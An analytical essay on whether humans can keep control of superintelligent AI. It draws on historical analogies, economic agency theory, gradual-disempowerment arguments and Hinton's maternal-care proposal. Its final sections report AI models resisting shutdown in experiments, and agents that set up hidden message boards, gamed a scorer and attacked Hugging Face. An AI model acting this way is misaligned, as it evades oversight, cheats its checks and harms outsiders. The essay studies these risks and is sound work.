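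Al-Salih Ayyub, who became sultan of Egypt in 1240, bought large numbers of mamluks after other troops had deserted him. They served him well until he died in November 1249, during a French crusade against Egypt, and then helped defeat the crusaders. His son Turanshah arrived to take the throne and began giving important posts to his own followers. In May 1250 a group of his father's mamluks killed him, and later that year a mamluk named Aybak became sultan. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottoman conquest of 1517.

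The mamluks were better soldiers than their masters, though no more intelligent, and Turanshah had no other force strong enough to send against them. This supports the claim in premise 3 that an overseer may be too weak to correct those who serve him, and 267 years of mamluk rule is close enough to the permanence in premise 5. The case fits premise 2 less well, because obedience didn't decay gradually under al-Salih. The training had made the mamluks loyal to him personally, and the arrangement collapsed when the overseer changed. A company that trained a machine to serve it might face a similar problem after a takeover or a change of government.

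The Ottomans also had slave soldiers, the janissaries. Janissaries killed Sultan Osman II in 1622 and interfered in politics for two more centuries, but in 1826 Mahmud II destroyed the corps with artillery and loyal troops. A ruler could therefore recover control long after losing much of it, provided he had a force separate from the rebels.

### Able people who obey

Optimists about control often point out that brilliant people obey laws that less brilliant people write and enforce. A physicist with a Nobel prize pays taxes, and if she refuses, a judge of ordinary ability can make her. In some countries, such people have obeyed the law for centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that the more capable party always ends up in charge.

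But the physicist is one person among millions. She is cleverer than any official she meets, but not than the whole state, which has thousands of specialists and far more force. She also needs other people to grow her food and build her instruments, and she probably agrees with most of the laws anyway. A superintelligence, as defined here, exceeds human organisations as well as individuals, so it would lack the physicist's main reason to obey. The example shows that people can control someone moderately more intelligent than themselves when they greatly outnumber her.

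A court will also back a company's board or owners if they dismiss an expert manager who then refuses to leave. But this power depends on what everyone else does. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. More than nine-tenths of the staff threatened to resign, and Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats. The company depended on people who preferred him, so he didn't need to be more intelligent than the board.

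### Hinton's mother and baby

Hinton has given up on making superintelligent machines obey. At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed building "maternal instincts" into them instead. Rogelberg quotes him as saying of such a machine, "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." Hinton said that a mother controlled by her baby is the only model we have of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one.

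Hinton has kept to the idea since. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when he was asked in November 2025 whether work on it had begun, he answered "Not really". At a conference in Toronto in spring 2026, he said that machines must "care more about us than they do about themselves", and that only such machines could protect people from rogue ones. He called this "the best I can do here, so far", according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology site. In August 2026 he said he didn't believe people could keep control by outthinking the machines, but that people might be able to make them benevolent "because we're still in control" (Egan, in *Godfather of AI*). That October he told The Telegraph that humanity would be "toast" without such safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026).

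The obvious objection is that the baby does not control its mother. Its crying reliably gets it milk and company, which would count as a small amount of control on Chin and colleagues' definition. But it cannot overrule her, limit what she does or choose another mother, and she decides where it lives and whether it is vaccinated. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, takes up the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against a person's immediate wishes for the sake of that person's wider good. Babies also grow up and make their own decisions, whereas people might remain dependent on a superintelligence for ever.

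Hinton seems to accept this loss. At the Starmus festival in October 2026, he said that people should think of these machines as mothers and not as ridiculous assistants, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. His proposal therefore amounts to conceding most of the pencil argument, because people would give up the machine's obedience and rely on its goodwill, with a cry for help as their main means of correcting it.

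#### Is maternal care reliable enough?

Dupré objects in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that maternal instinct is neither universal nor automatic. Many mothers feel no immediate bond with a newborn, and the bond often develops through experience. Hinton had mentioned that social pressure, as well as instinct, leads mothers to look after their children.

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy reports in *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* that mothers kill or abandon infants more often where they lack other forms of birth control. A baby wants everything its mother has, but she must keep something back for herself and her other children (*Mother Nature*, a London Review of Books review of Hrdy's work). Female primates may abandon or kill infants they lack the resources to raise (*Our nature is nurture*, Scientific American). Maternal care therefore depends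 partly on circumstances, so a machine that always cared more about people than about itself would need to be more devoted than evolution has made mothers.

Nobody knows how to copy the mechanism either. TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's point that maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and particular neural mechanisms, none of which a computer has. This makes copying a mother's brain a poor plan, but a machine might come to care in some other way. The objection also applies to obedience, which nobody knows how to build reliably.

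#### Would the machine keep its care?

A machine that could rewrite itself could remove its own concern for people. Hinton replies that it wouldn't want to. A mother whose baby wakes her may wish she could sleep, but she wouldn't choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. This is the drive to protect one's goals that Omohundro described, and here it would benefit people. In the earlier model of growing faults, it would stop care from weakening between generations. But it would protect a slightly mistaken idea of care just as firmly, and people could no longer correct it. Hinton said only that "most of them" would keep the instinct.

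Balogh tried to build lasting care on a very small scale. In his simulated world, a "child" network earns rewards for its own task, while simulated people sometimes ask it for water that may be poisoned. During training, a "mother" network judges the child's proposed actions and blocks harmful ones. The child learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by how acceptable it is for the person affected. A veto then rules out all actions that score below one half, unless they all do. For example, if the water is poisoned and the child has two steps left to help, spending one step on its own task looks harmless but leaves too little time to help safely, so the only permitted action is to replace the water.

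The care persisted after the mother left, and no reward for the child's own task, however large, could override the veto. In one set of experiments, the protected networks caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes. Balogh showed that a weaker safeguard, which multiplies the value of each action by a factor for care instead of forbidding bad actions, fails once the child's own reward is large enough.

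But in this experiment the care lasted because the child could not alter the veto or the rule that protected its learning. Balogh's construction is therefore closer to control than to goodwill, and something outside the machine would have to keep the veto in place. Hinton's argument needs the child to choose to keep the veto and the rule, and Balogh has no general result on whether it would. He also did not test a child more capable than its mother.

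### What goodwill might do for ants

Goodwill could also fail because the stronger party can't tell what the weaker one would want. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* sets aside whether a machine would want to follow instructions and asks what people could sensibly tell it to do. Humans can't give examples of options they couldn't imagine, so Conitzer supposes that ants have somehow aligned people with the ants' interests and writes seven short memoirs in the voices of these people.

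The people in the opening memoir spear anteaters and build bridges for the ants. They never study disease, because ants have no notion of it, and when a plague comes they watch the colonies die. In another memoir, people enjoy killing anteaters so much that they farm anteaters and release them beside the colonies. Ants couldn't have foreseen this or understood it even afterwards.

Conitzer then considers two restrictions on what people may do. If they may only give the ants information, people can tell them where to find food but can't explain a fungus. If they may take only actions that ants would recognise, people can lead an infected ant away from the colony but can't use an antifungal treatment. Both rules prevent some strange uses of power, but the colonies collapse under either one.

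The last two memoirs remove most of the limits. In one, people who treat the ant hill as sacred fill other planets with laboratories to defend it, but never ask whether the ants might like to live elsewhere. In the other, people set up a council to decide what ants would want if they understood what people understand. After some controversy, it concludes that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, because ants that understood physics would no longer be much like ants. The council may be acting on its own view of what is good for the ants.

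He doesn't claim his memoirs cover every possibility, and he allows that some of the outcomes might be acceptable. A caring machine might cure human diseases and leave people alone, which many people would be happy with.

The main weakness of the comparison is that people, unlike ants, have language and can learn new concepts, so they can agree to things they don't fully understand. A patient who knows no surgery can sensibly agree to an operation when a doctor tells him it will probably save his life. Conitzer considers whether people could keep learning, with help from AI, until they understood everything important, but he sees no reason to be confident that they could. His argument is strongest where the consequences of a choice, and not just the methods, are too strange for anyone to explain.

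### Do cleverer agents cost more?

Economists have a large body of theory about relying on someone who knows more than you do. They call the person who wants something done the *principal* and the person who does it the *agent*. The two want different things, and the principal can't see everything the agent does. If the agent earns more than it would take to compensate them for the work, the extra is an *agency rent*.

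For example, suppose an owner has a project that is worth 200 if it succeeds. It succeeds half the time if the agent is lazy and nine times in ten if the agent works hard, which costs the agent 20. The owner can't observe effort, so she offers a bonus b for success and nothing for failure. The agent works hard if

0.9b − 20 ≥ 0.5b

so the bonus has to be at least 50. The agent then receives 45 on average for effort that cost 20, which leaves a rent of 25. The owner keeps 135, compared with 100 if she paid no bonus and the agent was lazy.

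If the owner instead hires a more capable agent who always succeeds when working hard, the necessary bonus falls to 40 and the rent to 20. She keeps 160, which is more than before.

The economist Robin Hanson used this theory against a warning by Christiano, who feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals and gain influence until people lost control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson replied that the literature "has not found that smarter agents are more problematic, all else equal". Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet those agents still earn only modest rents. He imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage a kingdom, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI is radically different has to explain why.

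The record of child monarchs is mixed. Edward V of England was twelve when he became king in 1483, and within three months his capable uncle and protector had taken the throne as Richard III. Louis XIV became king of France at four. His very able chief minister, Cardinal Mazarin, governed for years and made one of the largest private fortunes in the country, but Louis was still king when Mazarin died. Mazarin's fortune looks like an agency rent. Richard was able to take the throne partly because he had a plausible claim to it, which Mazarin did not.

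#### The reply

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, answered that the theory is consistent with Christiano's fear. AI systems might earn ordinary rents, save them and later use them to take power. If an agent spends his wages on a gun and shoots the principal, models of agency rents do not include that harm.

They also found that the theory hardly covers a principal who is less capable than the agent. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they knew of only two papers in which the principal was the less rational party. Hanson says that the usual agent is perfectly rational, but the usual principal is too, so those models have no capability gap. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent.

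Suppose, in the example, that the abler agent can fake a success at a cost of 5, and the owner has never thought of this. Faking earns the agent 35, while honest hard work earns only 20, so the agent fakes and the owner pays the bonus of 40 for nothing. But this result follows almost directly from the assumption that she doesn't know about the faking. Carlier and Davidson therefore doubt that more models of this kind would settle how dangerous AI is, since people disagree about whether real overseers would overlook such tricks.

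The models also usually assume that a court will enforce the contract. Armstrong argued in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson think the assumption is reasonable while machines are about as intelligent as people, or if other powerful machines enforce the contract. People can sometimes manage without a court because each side wants to keep doing business with the other. But a machine that the police and army couldn't restrain would have little to gain from future business with people, since it could copy itself or work with other machines.

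One reader objected that nobody will sign legal contracts with AI systems. On this view, the "contract" is the set of motives that developers give the machine, and the machine will enforce it because it wants to keep those motives. The objection is fair, but it still depends on whether developers can instil the right motives. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) notes that human contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. For example, a contract for peas might not specify what happens if they are rotten. Custom and courts fill such gaps between people. A machine would have to fill them as people would wish, with less experience of what people take for granted.

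Hanson was not persuaded. He replied in the comments that people can complain about the assumptions of any theory, and that real agency relations already involve plenty of things the principal hasn't thought of. He also said his claim was about who has to provide the argument, not about strong evidence. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) recommends the principal-agent framework for studying AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals.

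Hanson is right that intelligence alone doesn't make an agent dangerous. But he also lists other traits that make agents harder to manage, including hiding more of what they know and do, being harder to replace, and being able to coordinate easily. A superintelligence might have all of these traits, and its owner could lose control because of them.

### What the lasting arrangements have in common

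In most arrangements where the less capable side stays in charge, the two sides have similar minds, each needs the other, and someone outside the relationship can enforce its terms.

| Relation | Similar minds? | Does each need the other? | Can an outsider enforce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifted citizen and the state | Yes | Yes | Yes: police and courts |
| Expert manager and owners | Yes | Yes | Yes: courts |
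| Mother and baby | Partly | Mostly the baby needs the mother | Partly: relatives and the state |
| Mamluks and Turanshah | Yes | Only weakly | No: the mamluks were the strongest force |
| Humans and gorillas | Only slightly | No | No |

The main exception is the mother and baby. She looks after it without needing it much, but the baby isn't in charge. David Hume described a similar position in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He imagined rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make anyone feel their resentment. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat them gently, but no duty of justice, because justice depends on both sides being able to gain from it. Gentle treatment might be all that people could expect from a superintelligence that no longer needed them.

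A machine might share some of these features at first. Today's systems learn largely from human writing, so they have many human concepts, although using a concept doesn't guarantee caring about it. They also need people to supply electricity, make chips and repair buildings, but that need, and the influence it gives people, would shrink as robots took over the work. The stable human cases therefore give more support to the hope that control could last through a transition than to the hope that it could last for ever.

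Outside enforcement is the hardest to maintain. If no human institution could restrain the machine, other machines would have to, as Mahmud's gunners restrained the janissaries. The gunners succeeded because they were not janissaries themselves. Machines that police a superintelligence would likewise need to be independent of it, and copies of the same model would not be.

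## How dependence and competition change the overseer

People could also lose control of a machine that never disobeys them, because relying on it changes them. An overseer gets used to advice that is nearly always right, stops checking it, and gradually loses the skill to check it. Rivals pull ahead by letting machines make their decisions, so the overseer hands over more decisions too. He still has the right to overrule the machine, but he no longer knows enough to do so well.

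### Advice that is usually right

Suppose checking a machine's recommendation takes £5 of someone's time, a bad recommendation costs £1,000, and a skilled checker catches 80 per cent of the bad ones. If one recommendation in 100 is bad, each check saves £8 on average, so it is worth doing. If the machine improves until only one in 1,000 is bad, a check saves 80p, and a sensible manager stops paying for it. The checkers then get out of practice. Once they catch only 20 per cent of errors, a check saves just £2 even if the machine gets worse and one recommendation in 100 is bad again, so checking is no longer worth £5 at an error rate where it used to be.

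Experiments suggest that even experts defer heavily to AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

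Those radiologists still had their skills but didn't use them. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. When the doctors worked without the software, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

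Beginners who rely on AI may never acquire the skills needed to oversee it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill an overseer needs most.

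These studies cover short periods and narrow tasks, and people can preserve a skill through practice, which is why airlines make pilots train in simulators. But practice costs money, and employers may not think it worth paying for. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that firms and individuals will stop investing in human abilities as soon as they expect machines to take over the work, which may be well before the machines can do it.

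The earlier model of growing faults shows how this could undo a stable arrangement even if the machine's tendency to go wrong stays the same. Suppose faults would grow by 10 per cent each generation without correction, and overseers start by removing 30 per cent of them. If the share they remove then falls by a tenth of its value each generation, the faults shrink for twelve generations, to about 28 per cent of their original size. They then grow, passing their original size in the thirty-fourth generation.

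### When rivals delegate

An overseer who sees this coming might insist on approving every important decision. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that require human approval to fall behind competitors that give machines more authority, because the machines will make better and faster decisions about investment and supplies.

Suppose two companies start at the same size. One keeps human approvals and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the other drops them and grows by 10 per cent. After 20 years the careful company has 28 per cent of their combined business, and after 50 years it has 9 per cent. Machines then make most of the decisions in that industry, even if the careful company keeps all its human approvals.

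If delegation causes disasters that each halve the faster company's size, the careful company does better in the long run when those disasters come more often than about once in 15 years. So a company has a commercial reason to avoid careless delegation when failures are frequent and it bears the losses itself. But losing the ability to overrule its machines does it no commercial harm as long as they keep performing well.

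The right to overrule can outlast the ability to do so by centuries. The British monarch may still formally refuse to approve a bill that Parliament has passed, but no monarch has done so since Queen Anne in 1708. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, expects something similar to happen to elected politicians. He told the podcaster Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that politicians would gradually become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He doesn't think this would be bad at first, because politicians already depend on human advisers and machines may help them represent voters better. Later, though, voters might keep electing candidates who promise human oversight and find that none can deliver it.

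Aguirre's slow chief executive loses control of decisions because he can't keep up with the company, but a minister with plenty of time could also lose control because she can't say what is wrong with the advice she gets. She could ask for a review, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the review may depend on more AI.

### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* extends the argument from individual overseers to whole societies. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because these systems cannot run without human participation. People also influence them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but that influence also depends partly on people being needed. For example, a strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.

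In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Companies therefore make things people want, and people can afford them because companies need their labour. If the economy grew tenfold while the workers' share fell from 60 to 6 per cent, workers would be no poorer, but they would have a tenth of their former influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

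Culture has had a similar safeguard. Until recently, ideas could spread only through people, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Machines that write, recommend and learn from one another's output could keep such an ideology going without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduce it so easily.

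States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, so even a dictator has some reason to keep people healthy and educated, and to avoid orders that soldiers would refuse. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live on oil revenue as evidence that governments become less responsive when they don't need taxpayers. AI could provide a much larger income that doesn't depend on taxpayers, along with police and soldiers that never refuse an order.

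The oil states are mixed evidence. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens little say in government but treat them generously. Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, but it was a democracy long before it found oil. Institutions built while people are still needed may therefore last for some time afterwards.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that relying on a healthy institution to correct a failing one can just move the problem. If machines take most jobs, a government could tax the machines' owners and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then depend on the government for their living, while the government would no longer depend on them for revenue. Duvenaud adds that people living on a fixed pool of public money would have reason to fear one another's political influence, because each group's gain would be another's loss.

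People could lose influence over AI systems as a whole even if each system followed its instructions faithfully. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume technical progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is a weakness, because mass unemployment or political turmoil could stop investment in AI long before people became irrelevant. An interruption would give people time to recover some influence, if they used it well.

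### Aristocrats and kings

Even people who own the machines could lose power. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that ownership doesn't preserve power when an economy changes quickly. The English landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution in a very strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. Duvenaud remarks that the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs personally, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. He makes a similar point about kings, who once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads with little freedom to act.

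A common objection is that the aristocracy's decline was no catastrophe, since most aristocrats went on living comfortably and nearly everyone else became better off. On this view, people could similarly live on property and pensions among far more powerful machines, with the law protecting them as it now protects retired people from stronger neighbours. Some add that the machines deserve a share of power too if they have experiences that matter morally.

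Duvenaud believes the English aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms, but he grants much of the objection. He says he has no "slam-dunk" argument that people couldn't keep a small income for ever, and he expects most people to live very well for a while, perhaps a long while. He worries about what happens once the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre might then look like an outrageous waste if the same resources could run millions of artificial minds.

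The aristocrats kept their comforts under laws that other humans made and enforced, and the new industrialists had no use for most of what the aristocrats owned. Groups without the protection of such shared laws have often done much worse. The Indigenous peoples of North America, for example, lost most of their land to more powerful newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues note that many of their cultures now flourish artistically but have little influence on the states around them.

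The objection also accepts the loss of control and disputes only whether it would be bad, which the five premises leave open.

### Does intelligence bring power?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University deny that people will lose control just because machines become more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both transformed societies. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an essay about the dispute, their central disagreement with people who fear superintelligence is over whether capability alone gives a machine power. In their view, a capable machine has only the power that people and institutions allow it, so they look for safety mainly in institutions, incentives and regulation.

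Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, and that they should. A machine therefore can't remove them by improving its own design. For example, software that designs excellent medicines still can't sell one without a regulator's approval. The guide says parts of the framework may eventually need revision, but not within the period anyone can usefully predict.

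This is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence and power as the same thing, but it assumes that people will keep deciding how much power to hand over, and critics doubt that they can. Jack Clark of Anthropic, writing in Import AI (2026), says that AI cannot be a normal technology if it advances as far as he expects, and that dismissing it leaves societies merely reacting to it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. It insists that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks. A government that accepts this reasoning will find it hard to limit the power it hands over as much as it would like.

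The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks people have already handed a good deal of control to machines. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) mentions guided missiles; Dead Hand, a Soviet system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead; and the trading algorithms that contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, when markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes.

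Two of these cases had more encouraging outcomes. After the crash, American regulators made exchanges pause trading in any share whose price moved too sharply. The rule applied to everyone, so no trader could gain an advantage by ignoring it. The journalist David Hoffman reported in his 2009 book *The Dead Hand* that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic system but, even under the pressure of the Cold War, built one that left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

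Competition therefore doesn't constrain the decision much where one authority can bind all the competitors. No such authority exists between states, and a country that limits its own machines may end up weaker than one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues still favour legal limits, such as compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more valuable the work a limit prevents, the more people will gain by getting around it.

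### What owning better software has done so far

Owning far better software has not generally made people lose power. AI Impacts lists this point against its own argument, and it is probably the best evidence on the optimists' side, because it comes from decades of experience rather than from forecasts. The case of the doctors in Poland also fits, since they seem to have lost some skill but their clinics could still switch the software off.

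Ownership has worked partly because owners could judge the results, as a driver can tell whether her route planner took her to the right street. AI Impacts quotes the researcher Ajeya Cotra's example of an owner who can't judge. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and must choose someone to run it, with no trusted adult to help him. Interviews, work trials and references may not help him tell which of the many applicants have his interests at heart and which only seem to, and owning the company doesn't help either.

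Software owners who distrust a program can also turn to other people, by hiring an expert or buying a rival product. Christiano wrote in 2014, in another passage that AI Impacts quotes, that direct control would become harder once machines did nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. The experts an owner could hire would then be machines too. The record so far is strong evidence that people can own better tools and still control them, but it is much weaker evidence about a time when no person understands the work.

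### The master of an obedient machine

Nielsen raises a problem that would remain even if people solved all of these. A perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its master enormous power, and that could be disastrous even if people stayed in control. He accuses many AI researchers of confusing control over a superintelligence with safety from it.

Nielsen imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking a superintelligence for help with a weapon. A well-designed machine would refuse, but some armies and open-source groups will want machines with fewer restrictions, and they can adapt the methods that companies use to build safe ones. He therefore calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation", by which he means that less restricted machines will spread even if one developer's machine stays aligned, because building something that understands the world is a clearer goal than agreeing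 on what it should refuse to do.

A machine designed to defer to its overseer could also free a ruler from the people who now restrain him, which would be dangerous if he were a tyrant. Nicolae Ceaușescu lost power in Romania in December 1989 after the army stopped obeying him. Kulveit and colleagues warn that an automated security force would never refuse orders in this way, and might also stop protests before they began.

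Nielsen thinks alignment work can increase the danger because it makes AI easier to sell. Training on human approval made ChatGPT polite enough to become very popular, and its success helped set off the race towards superintelligence. He would rather see people work on governance and on defences outside the AI companies. In a postscript, he considers the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's reply that if a single superintelligence is going to dominate the world, its alignment matters more than anything. Nielsen answers that alignment is necessary, but he thinks companies will pay for plenty of it anyway.

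It is doubtful that companies will pay for enough, since they may pay for good behaviour that customers notice and neglect hidden faults. Nielsen's main point holds despite this objection. Lasting obedience, which the pencil argument treats as the outcome to hope for, is good only if others can trust or restrain the overseer. Nielsen accepts that institutions have coped with great increases in destructive power before, and notes that the American military, despite its enormous power, has never staged a coup. But he thinks it foolish to assume that governments will adapt fast enough this time.

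### "Handover"

On 22 November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned of losing control and wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. He expects AI to speed up nearly every field beyond what people can understand or monitor, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He called it "lazy" to think, as many in his industry do, that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely.

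The next day he added that the leaders of other laboratories had already said much of this, and that his own point was that the path was not inevitable (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model for months, and a proposal by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that all laboratories use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to make AI improve itself. It matters that the proposal covers all laboratories, because one that did this alone could fall behind like the careful company.

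Wang's statement shows that a senior executive regards the handover as a choice, but it doesn't show that his company will choose differently. Laboratories paused some work in 2026. But according to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down or that governments should intervene. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and governments to negotiate an agreement with China. He said this would mean taking power away from the industry's leaders.

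## What the behaviour of AI systems shows so far

Fithian's demand is based on the assumption that existing AI systems already give enough cause for alarm. None of them is vastly smarter than its overseers in every respect, so nobody can yet test the balanced-pencil argument directly. But they do work faster than people, run in thousands of copies, and outdo specialists in a few fields. Christiano argued in November that a surge of AI-driven advances in mathematics during October 2026 had surpassed the previous decade's, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026).

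Existing AI systems can help test whether people can build an obedient machine (premise 1), whether small faults grow (premise 2) and whether a slower overseer catches them in time (premise 3). They can't test whether a loss of control is permanent (premise 5), because people have so far been able to stop the machines that misbehaved.

Today's failures to control AI systems are better evidence about future oversight than today's successes. If people can't reliably correct a machine of roughly their own ability, they will probably do worse with a more capable one, unless the fault was a misunderstanding that a cleverer machine would avoid. We learn less from successes because, as MIRI argued with its example of Bob, the mock dictator, a machine too weak to win has little to gain by resisting. Newspapers report incidents but not the far more numerous runs in which nothing happens, so a planned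 test with a known number of runs deserves more weight than a news story.

### Machines that avoid being switched off

The simplest way to test whether a machine resists shutdown is to give it some work and try to switch it off before it finishes. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that their computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 interfered in 7 of 100 runs when instructed to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 runs without that instruction.

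Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, extended Palisade's experiment to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models differed greatly, and some interfered with shutdown in up to 97 per cent of trials despite explicit instructions not to. Models obeyed this instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is surprising because developers usually train models to give the system prompt priority.

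Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubted that the models wanted to survive. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they pointed out that the models had been told both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which came first. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini that the shutdown took priority, the interference disappeared. Palisade then tried clearer instructions, which reduced interference, but Grok 4 and o3 still sometimes resisted. Models also resisted more when Palisade told them they would never run again. Ambiguity alone doesn't explain that, though a model might be imitating the many stories in which machines fight for their lives.

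The motive for resisting shutdown matters less to the pencil argument than it might seem. Russell's coffee robot resists only so that it can finish its errand, but the overseer is no better off for that. But if unclear orders cause the resistance, overseers can write clearer ones, and that seems to work for most models at this level of capability. It is hard to be sure, because a model with no failures in 100 runs could still have a true failure rate of almost 3 per cent. The models were also only doing sums. A machine a month into a large project would have more to lose from a shutdown, and nobody has tested that case nearly as thoroughly.

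### Seven hundred agents in July

In July 2026, a small fault grew while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Hundreds of the agents ended up attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

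According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the trouble began with test tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but on 8 July one agent with an impossible task set up an unsanctioned message board. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it to send over 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of those agents took part in the attack, which began on 11 July.

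Hundreds of agents attacked another company. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them, and only secondarily trying to steal the answers. They had already found a way to cheat, but they carried out the attack in case the scorer checked how they had reached their results. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had never built that check.

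This is the best evidence so far for premise 2. An impossible task led to cheating, which led to joint research on cheating and then to an attack on outsiders. The agents recruited and organised one another. One of them issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. In terms of the earlier generation model, r was well above 1 for several days.

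The growth was also far faster than the response. If the number of agents using the board rose from one to 50 in about four hours, it grew by a factor of e roughly every hour. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. By the pendulum's formula, an overseer that slow cannot control a fault that grows that fast.

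But the growth didn't continue at that rate, because only running agents could join the board. Activity fell sharply once many of the runs ended on 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI knew who the attackers were. METR doesn't know why so many runs stopped when they did. Whatever the reason, their ending stopped much of the activity, which no overseer was stopping. But in a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, and that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

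#### Following instructions, or something else?

Infobae's *El ‘padrino de la IA’ advierte sobre el desarrollo de esta tecnología* (2026) describes how the attack divided people in technology. Some saw it as a sign of worse to come, while others accused them of attributing human traits to systems that only follow instructions. The computer scientist Ben Goertzel told Egan that such models are "amoral" rather than evil, and that they didn't know they were cheating.

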